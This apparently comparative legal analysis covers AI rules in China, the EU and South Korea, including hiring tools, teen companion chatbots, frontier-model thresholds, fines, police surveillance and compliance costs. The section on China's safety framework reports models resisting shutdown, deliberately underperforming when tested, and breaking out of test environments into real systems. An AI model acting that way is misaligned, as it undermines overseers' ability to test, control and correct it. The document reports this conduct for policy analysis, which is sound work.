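China's right to refuse is the broadest as written but may be the least useful to this applicant. Refusing an automated rejection doesn't get the applicant an interview, whereas a shopper who refuses personalised prices can still buy the product. The applicant needs a new decision involving a human, and the 2024 draft by Zhang Linghan and other scholars would add a right to one.†

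The PIPL helps applicants more in court. An applicant can sue an employer that refuses a request to exercise these rights. If the employer's data processing caused damage, the employer must prove it wasn't at fault. This is an exception to the Supreme People's Court's general rule that claimants must prove fault.

### A companion chatbot used by teenagers

The second product is an app in which users create a character that remembers their conversations and messages them first. It has 300,000 monthly users in each market, many of them aged 13 to 17.

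China has detailed rules for such apps. The CAC, the NDRC and three other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like interactive AI services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the earlier draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation beyond online content, into addiction and other psychological harm. It also warned that the burden would depend on whether the rules covered only companion chatbots or almost all chatbots.

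The final text narrows this somewhat. According to the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuous emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. They exclude tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research that don't involve such interaction. The companion app is clearly within scope. A general chatbot is harder to classify because the same product can help with homework and comfort a lonely user.

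In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the measures for unclear definitions and for not making clear which companies they regulate.† They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This would matter if the companion app ran on another company's model, since the app's owner designs the character but the model's developer shapes much of its output.

These measures don't mention foreign companies, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the measures are unlikely to apply to providers abroad.† The 2023 measures on generative AI do apply to foreign services available to the mainland public, so a foreign app would still need to complete a filing and label its output.

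**Assessment before launch.** The company must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office before it launches the app or adds companion features to an existing one. It must repeat the assessment if new technology changes the service significantly, if a risk to national security or the public interest appears, or if the app reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This app has 300,000 monthly users, so it has passed the monthly threshold.

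The assessment covers training data, crisis response, complaints and protections for minors and older people, as well as the number of users, their ages and how long they use the app. Provincial offices review the reports every year and can order a new assessment or inspect the company. App stores must also check that the company has completed its assessment and filings. According to Latham & Watkins, separate ethics rules from March 2026 require expert review of some high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

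**Minors.** The company may not offer virtual relatives, virtual partners or similar intimate relationships to anyone under 18. It needs a parent's or guardian's consent to offer other companions to children under 14. A virtual study partner for a 17-year-old is probably legal. It is unclear whether a virtual best friend would be, because the measures don't define "intimate".

The company must identify minors while respecting their privacy and let users challenge a wrong classification. It must switch minors to a special mode that offers time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending. These protections depend on identifying minors correctly, but an age check strict enough to stop teenagers from passing as adults means collecting more data about everyone.

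**Crisis response.** At registration, the company must collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact where necessary. If the app detects that a user is in extreme distress, it must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of self-harm or suicide, or faces a major financial loss, the company must intervene to help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

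The measures don't require a human to take over the conversation. They also set no test of how reliably the app recognises a crisis, whereas the standard for generative AI sets exact pass rates for content.† If the app misses a crisis, someone could die, but a false alarm could reveal a teenager's private conversation to a parent who is contributing to the teenager's distress. The choice between a guardian and another contact helps only if the company asked for both.

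**Dependence.** The company may not make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of its service. Nor may it pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. If a user seems too dependent on the app, it must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI. It must also remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use, so a teenager who opens the app for ten minutes, 20 times a day, would never see that reminder.

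When a user asks to stop, by voice, keyword or button, the app must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. The company must also announce in advance that it is closing the service, which matters to people who have talked to the same character for a year.

**Conversation data.** Users can copy or delete their chat histories. The company may not pass conversations to others without consent unless a law allows it, and it needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information. Under the PIPL, all personal information about children under 14 is sensitive, so the company can't routinely train models on a 13-year-old's conversations.

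**Penalties.** Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators start with a warning and an order to correct the problem. They can also stop new registrations. If the company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can shut down the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (at most about $30,000) if the breach endangered people's lives or health and caused harm.† A national law could set a much higher limit, as the scholars' 2023 and 2024 drafts do.

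### The same chatbot in the EU and South Korea

In the EU, the AI Act's transparency duties require the company to tell users that they're interacting with an AI, by their first interaction at the latest, and to mark the app's output as AI-generated. The Act doesn't require time reminders, a special mode for minors or contact with a parent in an emergency, and it doesn't list companion chatbots as a high-risk use.

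Voice analysis could change that. A system that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a person's voice, is on the EU's high-risk list, but the definition doesn't cover inferring emotions from typed messages. A company that added voice analysis to detect distress, as it might to comply with the Chinese measures, would face the EU's high-risk duties from December 2027. The duty to tell users about the analysis already applies.

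The main EU protection is the ban on harmful manipulation. A regulator would have to show that the app used manipulative or deceptive techniques, that these impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and distorted their behaviour, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. A separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including their age, suits this app better. The regulator would still have to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but wouldn't have to prove deception.

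Suppose a 15-year-old tries to leave the app at one in the morning and it generates a tearful plea to stay. In China, the company has broken the rule on leaving, whether or not anyone was harmed. In the EU, a single plea would probably not be enough, because the regulator would need evidence of a pattern and of harm, such as severe sleep loss or self-harm. If the regulator proved its case, the fine could be far larger than in China.

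An injured user may also have a claim for compensation. A new EU product liability directive is due to cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, and the claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. In China, a user would normally have to prove fault.† The interim measures could help the user do so, because a judge can treat them as evidence of the care a company should have taken.

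South Korea's AI Basic Act requires even less of this product. The company must give advance notice that the app uses generative AI and label its output. A companion chatbot doesn't fit any of the ten high-impact fields, and the Act doesn't ban manipulation or regulate dependence. MSIT could investigate a user's death despite the grace period, but under this Act it could ask about little more than the notice and the labels.

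Mills considers the Chinese rules on companion apps more specific than anything in force in the EU or the United States. They are much more specific than the rules in the EU and South Korea. Specific rules are easier to enforce, since an inspector can check within minutes whether the exit button works. But companies can also more easily comply with them without helping anyone. The measures are less than five months old, so it is too early to know whether Chinese teenagers are less dependent on these apps.

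### A frontier model

The third product is a language model with 500 billion active parameters, trained on 70 trillion tokens. Active parameters are those the model uses to process each token. Many large models have several times as many parameters in total, but those not used for a given token add almost no computation.

For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the factor of six in the usual estimate:

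training compute ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^13) = 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The estimate is 21 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 2.1 times South Korea's threshold of 10^26. The model crosses the EU threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens, or 5% of the training run, and the Korean one after about 33 trillion, just under half. It would still exceed the EU threshold even if the estimate were quite inaccurate, but it would fall below the Korean one if the true figure were less than about half the estimate.

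**In the EU**, the Commission presumes that this model poses systemic risk. With a training plan this large, the developer knows before training starts that the model will cross the threshold, so its two weeks to notify the Commission begin then. The Commission keeps a public list of such models, so customers and competitors will learn of the classification.

The developer then has both the basic duties for general-purpose models and the extra duties for systemic risk, even if it publishes the weights under an open-source licence. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative before launch.

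**In South Korea**, the Act's safety duties apply if a model meets all three of the decree's conditions. A new frontier model that passes the threshold meets one of them, and probably also meets the other two, on advanced technology and broad risk. A foreign developer with a turnover of €2 billion also needs a Korean representative because its turnover is well above the revenue limit.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the safety duties a world first for frontier AI. This can be true only of individual countries, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for five months. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can be both high-performance and high-impact. If the developer sold this model as a fully automated hiring service, the developer would have two sets of duties.

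**In China**, the developer's obligations depend on whether the public can use the model. The amount of compute triggers no obligations.† If the developer offers a chatbot to people in mainland China, it must go through nearly the same testing and filing as the developer of a much smaller one. If it keeps the model for its own researchers, it doesn't have to file, though ethics review may apply.

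A national Chinese law could change this answer more than any other in this section. Under the 2024 scholars' draft, a model of this size would probably count as "critical AI", which would require registration and a yearly risk assessment. Under the 2023 model law, the developer would need a permit before training if regulators put such models on the negative list. The 2024 draft would bring China closer to the EU, while the 2023 permit requirement would be stricter than the rules in either the EU or South Korea.

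### The largest fine for one breach

Suppose the model's developer has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion. In the EU, the maximum fine for breaching its duties as a model provider is 3% of that turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so here it is €60 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

| Breach | Calculation | Largest fine |
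|---|---|---|
| EU: a duty for general-purpose models | 3% × €2 billion | €60 million |
| South Korea: a safety duty, after ignoring an order | Fixed limit | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China: serious failure to stop prohibited content | Fixed limit in the Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million)† |
| China: launching a chatbot without filing | No fine in the 2023 measures themselves | Warning, correction or suspension† |

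The EU fine could be more than 3,000 times the Korean one. In practice, South Korea's grace period currently reduces its fine to nearly zero.

The comparison changes if the breach concerns personal data. If regulators counted the developer's whole turnover, the maximum fine would be €100 million under the PIPL (5%) and €80 million under the GDPR (4%). China's maximum fines can therefore be as high as Europe's where its legislature has passed a statute.

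A suspension could also cost more than the Chinese content fine. If the developer earned a tenth of its turnover in China, it would lose about €550,000 in revenue each day it was offline, and the loss would exceed 10 million yuan within three days.

### Duties by stage

| Product and stage | EU | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiring software:** before launch | Developer: risk management, data checks and conformity assessment, from December 2027 | Developer: risk, explanation and supervision plans if hiring is fully automated | Employer: assess effects on personal information before use; no AI filing† |
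| In use | Employer: human oversight, logs and notice to applicants, from December 2027 | Developer: supervision and records if high-impact; employer: publish criteria for fully automated decisions | Employer: transparent process and fair results |
| After harm | Explanation; human review of automated decisions | Explanation; refusal or human review of fully automated decisions | Explanation and refusal; employer must disprove fault in data claims; no express right to human review† |
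| **Companion chatbot:** before launch | Build in AI disclosure and marking; avoid banned manipulation | Prepare notice and labels | Security assessment, filing, age checks and minors' mode |
| In use | Disclose AI; mark output | Give notice; label output | Prevent dependence, respond to crises, remind users of time and allow easy exit |
| After harm | Fine for banned practices; product liability for newly marketed software | Possible MSIT investigation; ordinary civil claims | Correct the service or suspend it; small fine;† claim usually requires proof of fault† |
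| **Frontier model:** before launch | Notify Commission; test model and reduce risks; document it; adopt copyright policy | Assess and reduce risks if all conditions apply; appoint representative if foreign | If public: test data and answers, pass assessment and file; if internal: possible ethics review† |
| In use | Keep assessing risks; protect model; update documents | Monitor accidents; report to MSIT | If public: label output, remove illegal content and update tests† |
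| After harm | Report serious incidents; correct or withdraw model if ordered | Respond to accidents; obey correction orders | Stop and report illegal output; retrain or otherwise correct model; claim usually requires proof of fault† |

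## What safety means and who checks the state

Officials in mainland China and the EU both describe their tests of AI models as a matter of safety, but the tests cover different things. Before offering the frontier model to the public in mainland China, a developer would have to test its answers on politics, religion and history. In the EU, the developer would have to find out whether the model could cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

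### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and officials use it for food, computer networks and the state. English translations often need both words. The newsletter AI Safety in China uses "safe/secure", and a set of Chinese industry pledges has the English title *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025).

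Vocabulary explains only part of this breadth. German also has a single word for safety and security, *Sicherheit*, yet nobody reads the German version of the EU AI Act as a duty to protect the government. The rest comes from Chinese law. The National Security Law of 2015 defines national security as the relative absence of threats to a list of interests, which begins with the state's political power and also includes the people's welfare and economic development.

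Security officials apply this broad idea to AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described six main risks from AI, including one to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wanted a system to control such risks and ensure AI's "healthy and orderly development". The planned law's aim is officially described in very similar words, so a law for "healthy development" could protect the Communist Party's rule without any change of wording.

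Article 1 of the EU AI Act lists health, safety and fundamental rights as things to protect, and it includes democracy and the rule of law among those rights. The EU therefore protects a political order too, and it classes AI meant to influence elections as high-risk. But voters can remove a government under that order, whereas Chinese content rules protect the governing party from removal.

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Risk levels*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Chinese officials could adopt the same definition and reach very different results, because it leaves open what counts as harm. A chatbot that explains how to organise a protest against the government poses almost no risk under the EU Act, but it could fail the Chinese test for inciting subversion.

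Korean has separate words for safety (*anjeon*), national security (*anbo*) and information security (*boan*). The AI Basic Act pairs safety with trust, and lets the government support voluntary testing and certification of both safety and reliability. The pairing makes sense in a law meant to spread the use of AI, since people avoid products they distrust. But a certificate can make people more willing to use a product without making it safer, and an honest warning can make a product safer but discourage people from using it.

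### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's fullest official account of AI safety is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes it under the CAC's guidance and released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The full text is on the CAC's website.

The first version of the framework had the modest aim of promoting consensus and coordination among governments, companies and researchers, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards office in China. The committee has since published a new version every September, each going further on the risk that humans lose control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes this progression for the first two versions.

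| Version | Loss of human control | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | First official classification of AI risks |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Principles for grading risks; more on jobs and ethics |
| 3.0 (2026) | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown, hiding abilities and breaking into outside systems | Separate treatment of AI agents and of AI in robots and other machines |

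Discussion of loss of control had to be speculative in the first two versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. *Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction could exceed human control.

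The framework makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). It also sets a safety "bottom line", under which the authorities should act promptly against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, or human survival and development. It doesn't rank these four interests, so it doesn't settle which prevails when a user's right to criticise an official conflicts with what a regulator considers national security.

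TC260 divides the risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. A European regulator would recognise many of the inherent risks, such as false answers and biased algorithms, but not all of them. Under its framework, TC260 considers a model that generates "illegal information" unsafe even if the information is true. It also lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software, so an American ban on selling chips to China counts as an AI safety risk, as does a security flaw in the chips.

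The grading scheme dates from version 2.0, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 grades a risk by the system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, and matches safeguards to the grade. An agent that runs a city's power supply would rank high on all three, while a translation app with millions of users might rank high only on scale.

Unlike the EU's lists of uses, a grade that counts intelligence and scale can cover a capable general agent whose uses nobody has listed. But a high grade in China brings only recommendations, while a high-risk label in the EU brings legal duties backed by fines. That could change if the planned law adopted such a scheme. The Zhejiang scholars' draft, released ten days after version 3.0, also grades autonomy and impact.

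Wen Yuheng, a scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, confirmed in a state television interview that the framework is guidance without the force of law. But Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). No regulator could fine a company just for ignoring the framework, but an official reviewing the company's next filing could still hold that against it, and a judge might do the same when deciding whether the company was at fault.

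Some of the tests such a yardstick needs don't exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also quotes government researcher Li Yangchun, who describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and official spot checks.

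### Loss of control and weapons

The EU has the most developed binding rules on severe risks. For models with systemic risk, the voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories to always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and must show that the model stays within that limit. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a sample plan for doing this, written for a fictional developer and based mainly on the code's third draft. The weak point is that the company sets much of the limit itself, and the AI Office has few people to question it.

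South Korea's Act requires operators of systems above 10^26 FLOP to identify, assess and reduce risks, but this safety duty does not mention weapons or loss of control. Unless the ministry's guidance requires more, an operator could comply by studying accidents and bias thoroughly, without testing whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

Chinese leaders talk about these dangers more openly than the binding rules suggest. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. In May the CAC and other bodies had issued guidelines calling on developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into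 broader AI legislation.

The rules companies must meet to launch a product have changed less. AI Safety in China found in 2025 that the country's first national standards on AI security concentrated on current harms rather than emerging ones. The generative AI standard sets pass rates for a model's answers, but none for whether it resists shutdown. A separate emergency guideline helps companies grade and respond to AI incidents, but AI Safety in China notes that it doesn't explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models.

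Chinese institutions also disagree about how urgent these risks are. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, describes models that resist alignment as a frontier risk but ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, but judged the proposed countermeasures weak. This evidence fits the view of a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, who said that the government had put the subject on the table but "they haven't made up their mind".

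Chinese models pose the problem in practice. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported from its own monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control had stagnated.

Open-weight models are harder to control. TC260 points out that users can remove their safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit them. Wen's interviewer noted in a longer transcript, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that Version 3.0 also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models. But Version 3.0 is a guidance document, so no one can enforce this prohibition without another law.

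### Police, armies and security services

All of this concerns what companies build. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, classifies the first version of the Chinese framework as applying mainly to the private sector. Governments also use AI, and they can act on its output in ways no company can, such as by arresting someone.

The EU's best-known limit concerns facial recognition. Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using it live in publicly accessible places, except to:

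- search for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- find a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in the Act, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police can rely on an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must be looking for a particular person, and they need permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without permission but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

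The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage. These searches become high-risk in December 2027, when police will usually have to seek permission within 48 hours. Police systems go into a part of the EU database that the public can't see. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies.

In 2025, Hungary's parliament let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act. Their case depends partly on whether matching a photograph after a march counts as live identification. The Act's ban on live identification also covers short delays, so that police can't avoid it by waiting a few minutes, but the Act doesn't define a short delay.

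The exclusion for AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes leaves a wider gap. The exclusion applies whether a public agency or a private contractor runs the system. If police later use a military system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use. But a government can keep its surveillance of activists outside the Act by labelling it national security, and the activists then have to rely on national constitutions and human rights law.

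South Korea's Act has a similar exclusion and does not ban live facial recognition. It classifies certain uses of biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests as high-impact. For these uses, the Act requires risk management and supervision of the system, but not a judge's permission. South Korea's data protection law separately restricts how public bodies handle biometric data.

China has detailed rules on facial recognition that restrict companies more than police. Measures that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2025 forbid it in hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets. They also stop companies from making it the only way to prove one's identity when another method would work. Anyone who installs it in a public place needs a public-security reason and must put up a sign. The police can nearly always show such a reason because public security is their job, but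 a shopping centre may struggle to.

Chinese law puts some limits on officials. Under a 2025 State Council regulation on surveillance video, those who view recordings must follow legal procedures and take no more than their duties require. The Personal Information Protection Law also covers government bodies, although they needn't notify people if that would obstruct their work. When an agency breaks the law, a higher-level body orders it to correct the violation. These rules may restrain a policeman who looks up a former girlfriend, but they do much less to limit surveillance that his superiors want, and none of them requires a judge's approval.

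### Who can overrule the regulator

The CAC is a Communist Party office as well as a government agency. Under its other name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, it serves a Party body that sets internet policy. Its officials therefore work for the Party while deciding whether a chatbot's political answers, including any criticism of the Party, are acceptable.

A company can still challenge a penalty by asking for an administrative review and then suing under the Administrative Litigation Law. If the CAC made the decision, it also conducts the review. A court can cancel an unlawful decision, and it may decline to apply a departmental rule that conflicts with a national law, but it can't strike the rule down.

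Companies have a harder time challenging the filing process than a fine. The Administrative Licensing Law entitles licence applicants to a decision by a deadline, written reasons for any refusal and the right to sue. It also forbids ministries to create licences in their own rules. Because regulators call the approval of chatbots a filing, a company that has waited for months may struggle to claim any of these rights. If an official law set a deadline for filing, as the CASS scholars' model law does, it could give filing a higher legal rank and still make it easier to contest.

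Judges in China work under the Party's leadership. The constitution protects courts from interference by administrative bodies, organisations and individuals, but not by the Party. Judges do rule against agencies in ordinary cases, but a company is much less likely to win a dispute over political content. A company that needs approval for its next model also has a good reason to avoid suing over an earlier one.

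European regulators aren't free of politics either. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes European industry and negotiates trade deals, so a Commission that wanted to avoid a trade dispute could be lenient with the other country's AI companies. National authorities must act independently, and those that supervise AI in policing and migration must be as independent as data protection authorities. The Court of Justice, whose judges the Commission can't dismiss, can annul the Commission's decisions. These safeguards help only where someone is regulating, and many member states were late in setting up their authorities.

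In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT answers to the president and is responsible for promoting the industry it regulates. But if a company contests an administrative fine within 60 days, the fine lapses and a court decides the matter. The administrative courts can also cancel a correction order, and the Constitutional Court can strike down the AI Basic Act.

Journalists and campaigners can also hold a regulator to account if they know what it has done. Campaigners opposed the EU's plan to abolish registration for exempted systems and South Korea's principle of "allow first, regulate later", and legislators adopted neither. Campaigners lost on other issues, including the delay in the EU.

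China's regulators publish lists of the services they approve but not of those they refuse, and they partly mask the names of platforms they punish. Chinese scholars and state newspapers criticise vague definitions and overlapping agencies, often sharply, but they can't campaign in the same way against the Party's control of political content. Prosecutors provide some oversight by bringing public-interest cases, in some fields against agencies that neglect their duties, but they also answer to the Party.

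### Is China stricter than the EU?

People who say that China regulates AI more strictly than Europe are often thinking of chatbots. The answer changes with what the rules control.

| | EU | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Labels; ban on AI for intimate images without consent and child abuse material; other laws on illegal content | Labels; other laws on illegal content | Broad list of prohibited content, with tests before launch and removal afterwards |
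| Products | Bans and model duties now; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Duties for a narrow high-impact category, mostly without fines for now | Approval for public chatbots and detailed rules for companion apps; few AI duties for business tools |
| Government | Limits on police facial recognition; independent courts; national security excluded | Some duties for public-sector AI; independent courts; national security excluded | Internal procedures and supervision by higher-level officials |

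The claim is correct about content. It is also correct today about public chatbots and companion apps, but it is wrong about the most capable models, and it will be wrong about hiring software once the EU's high-risk duties begin. It is wrong about limits to government. Averaging the results for content, products and government would be meaningless, because strict limits on a chatbot do not protect a user when the danger comes from a police camera.

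Defenders of the Chinese approach can point to its speed. TC260 has rewritten its framework every year, and China had rules on companion apps in force by July 2026, the month the EU postponed its high-risk duties. Approval before launch also protects people who would never sue, such as a lonely 14-year-old. Wen argues that safeguards should match the risk, and that unsafe innovation does so much damage that it hardly counts as innovation. Defenders can also cite security. In the September essay, Chen warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, a risk any government would be careless to ignore.

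These are good arguments for fast rules and early product checks, but weaker ones for letting the same officials decide what counts as harm with nobody outside to correct them. Critics can reply that when one word covers both public safety and the security of the regime, officials may protect the regime at the public's expense. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he had warned colleagues about a new virus. A chatbot filtered to match the official position that month would have told patients not to worry. The police withdrew the reprimand in March, after Li had died of the disease. Independent courts and newspapers would have given Li somewhere else to take his warning, though they might not have corrected the mistake any faster.

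## Evidence on costs and benefits for AI companies

There is no good evidence yet on whether a law that promotes AI helps companies more than one that grades risk. The laws are new and can't be cleanly divided into these two types. The available evidence consists of cost estimates, company surveys, release dates and patent counts from officials, trade groups and researchers. Most of it measures costs, which are easier to see than benefits. For example, a company knows what it paid its lawyers but not how many customers chose its product because the law made them trust it.

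### The Commission's estimates of costs and savings

The best-known estimate for the EU is the Commission's from 2021, which found that a provider of high-risk AI would spend at most about €10,000 on compliance if it already followed standard business procedures. Some providers would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Only 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk, so most companies would pay neither. But costs would be much higher without technical standards, and legislators later added duties that the estimate didn't cover, such as staff training. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), there were still no reliable calculations of companies' costs in November 2025, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

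The same document estimates what companies would save each year under the Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, which legislators then changed:

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, not companies, promote AI literacy | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Companies keep a softer duty |
| High-risk duties wait for standards | 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) | €68–204 million | Delayed to fixed dates |
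| Simpler documents for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Adopted |
| No registration for systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | Registration kept, with a shorter form |

AI literacy makes up more than half of the total, but the figure of €1,000 per company is little more than a guess. In a survey the Commission ran in September 2025, 36% of respondents put their extra yearly cost at up to €10,000, and some put it higher. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many companies train their staff anyway. Companies will probably save less than the estimate because the final text of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), kept a duty on them.

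The estimate for the delay depends on even fewer answers. The survey went to signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, and 44 replied. One question asked how much more high-risk compliance would cost without standards. Of those who answered, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, and 26.67% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. With at most 44 respondents, these percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered. The Commission's average of 34% matches this calculation, which uses the middle of each range:

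0.20 × 80% + 0.1333 × 65% + 0.2667 × 35% + 0.40 × 0% = 34%

The Commission seems to have counted companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without those companies, the average expected increase would be about 57% and the saving would be €113–340 million. Missing standards plausibly raise costs, but the amount is very uncertain.

The smaller estimates have problems too. For small mid-caps, the Commission started with 38,000 companies and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that the Act's requirements affect a tenth of the developers. That gives about 520 companies, not the Commission's 1,250. The registration estimate is more useful, because it shows that companies had little at stake in the dispute over public registration: each would have saved about €100.

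These figures are all forecasts of administrative costs. They can't show whether a company dropped a product because of the Act, and they exclude the value of the protection that job applicants and borrowers lose during the delay. The Jacques Delors Centre, in *The EU's digital and AI omnibus*, criticises the estimates as overly simplistic and one-sided. Niestadt (2026) explains in a briefing for the European Parliament that the Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The European Commission's larger promise of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029, made in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), covers the whole package of digital reforms, of which the AI Act is a small part.

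### Late launches in Europe

In a 2025 survey by The App Association, a trade group, small technology companies in the EU and UK estimated that delayed AI models and launches cost them an average of between €94,000 and €322,000 a year. Nearly 60% of the European companies said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% in the US (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*).

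Almost half of the American companies also reported delays from regulation, although the US has no comprehensive federal AI law. The gap of about 16 percentage points between the American companies and the EU and British ones is therefore a better starting point than the 60%, but it doesn't measure the effect of the AI Act. The survey combined EU companies with British ones, which are based in a country without such an Act. The Act's high-risk duties had also not started when the results came out in October 2025. The companies estimated their own losses, and the group that published the results has an interest in lighter rules.

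Big technology products typically reach the EU three to five months after the US, according to Euronews (2025), which names regulation as one of several causes. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, offers a more systematic count for language models. It traces 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late in either market.

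The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies trained models on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release.

This is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because the researchers could check release dates. The reasons for each delay are less certain, since a company may publicly blame a law when its product wasn't ready. The data also cover only ten months of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, all before the Commission could enforce them. A count of releases can't include a model that a European start-up never built. It also omits products built on released models, so the longer delays that Euronews describes may be accurate too.

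The British figures help separate the effects of data rules from those of AI law, because Britain has data protection law similar to the EU's but no AI Act. GovAI thinks the EU's higher rate is likely due to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on data protection. If so, repealing the AI Act would have prevented few of these delays. American policy can also keep models out of Europe. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available model Fable and the version of Mythos it offered to selected organisations.

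### Korean start-ups before and after January 2026

Startup Alliance, a Korean start-up support organisation, surveyed 101 AI start-ups shortly before the AI Basic Act took effect. Only two (2%) had a plan for complying, according to The Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*. 48.5% did not know the law's details and had not prepared, and the same share knew about the law but had not prepared enough.

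Even if the 101 companies were a random sample, the true share with a plan could be as high as about 7%, still a small minority. It is less clear how much being unprepared mattered, because MSIT expected few existing products to count as high-impact, so many of these companies may have needed little more than a notice and a label. The enforcement decree was also still a draft.

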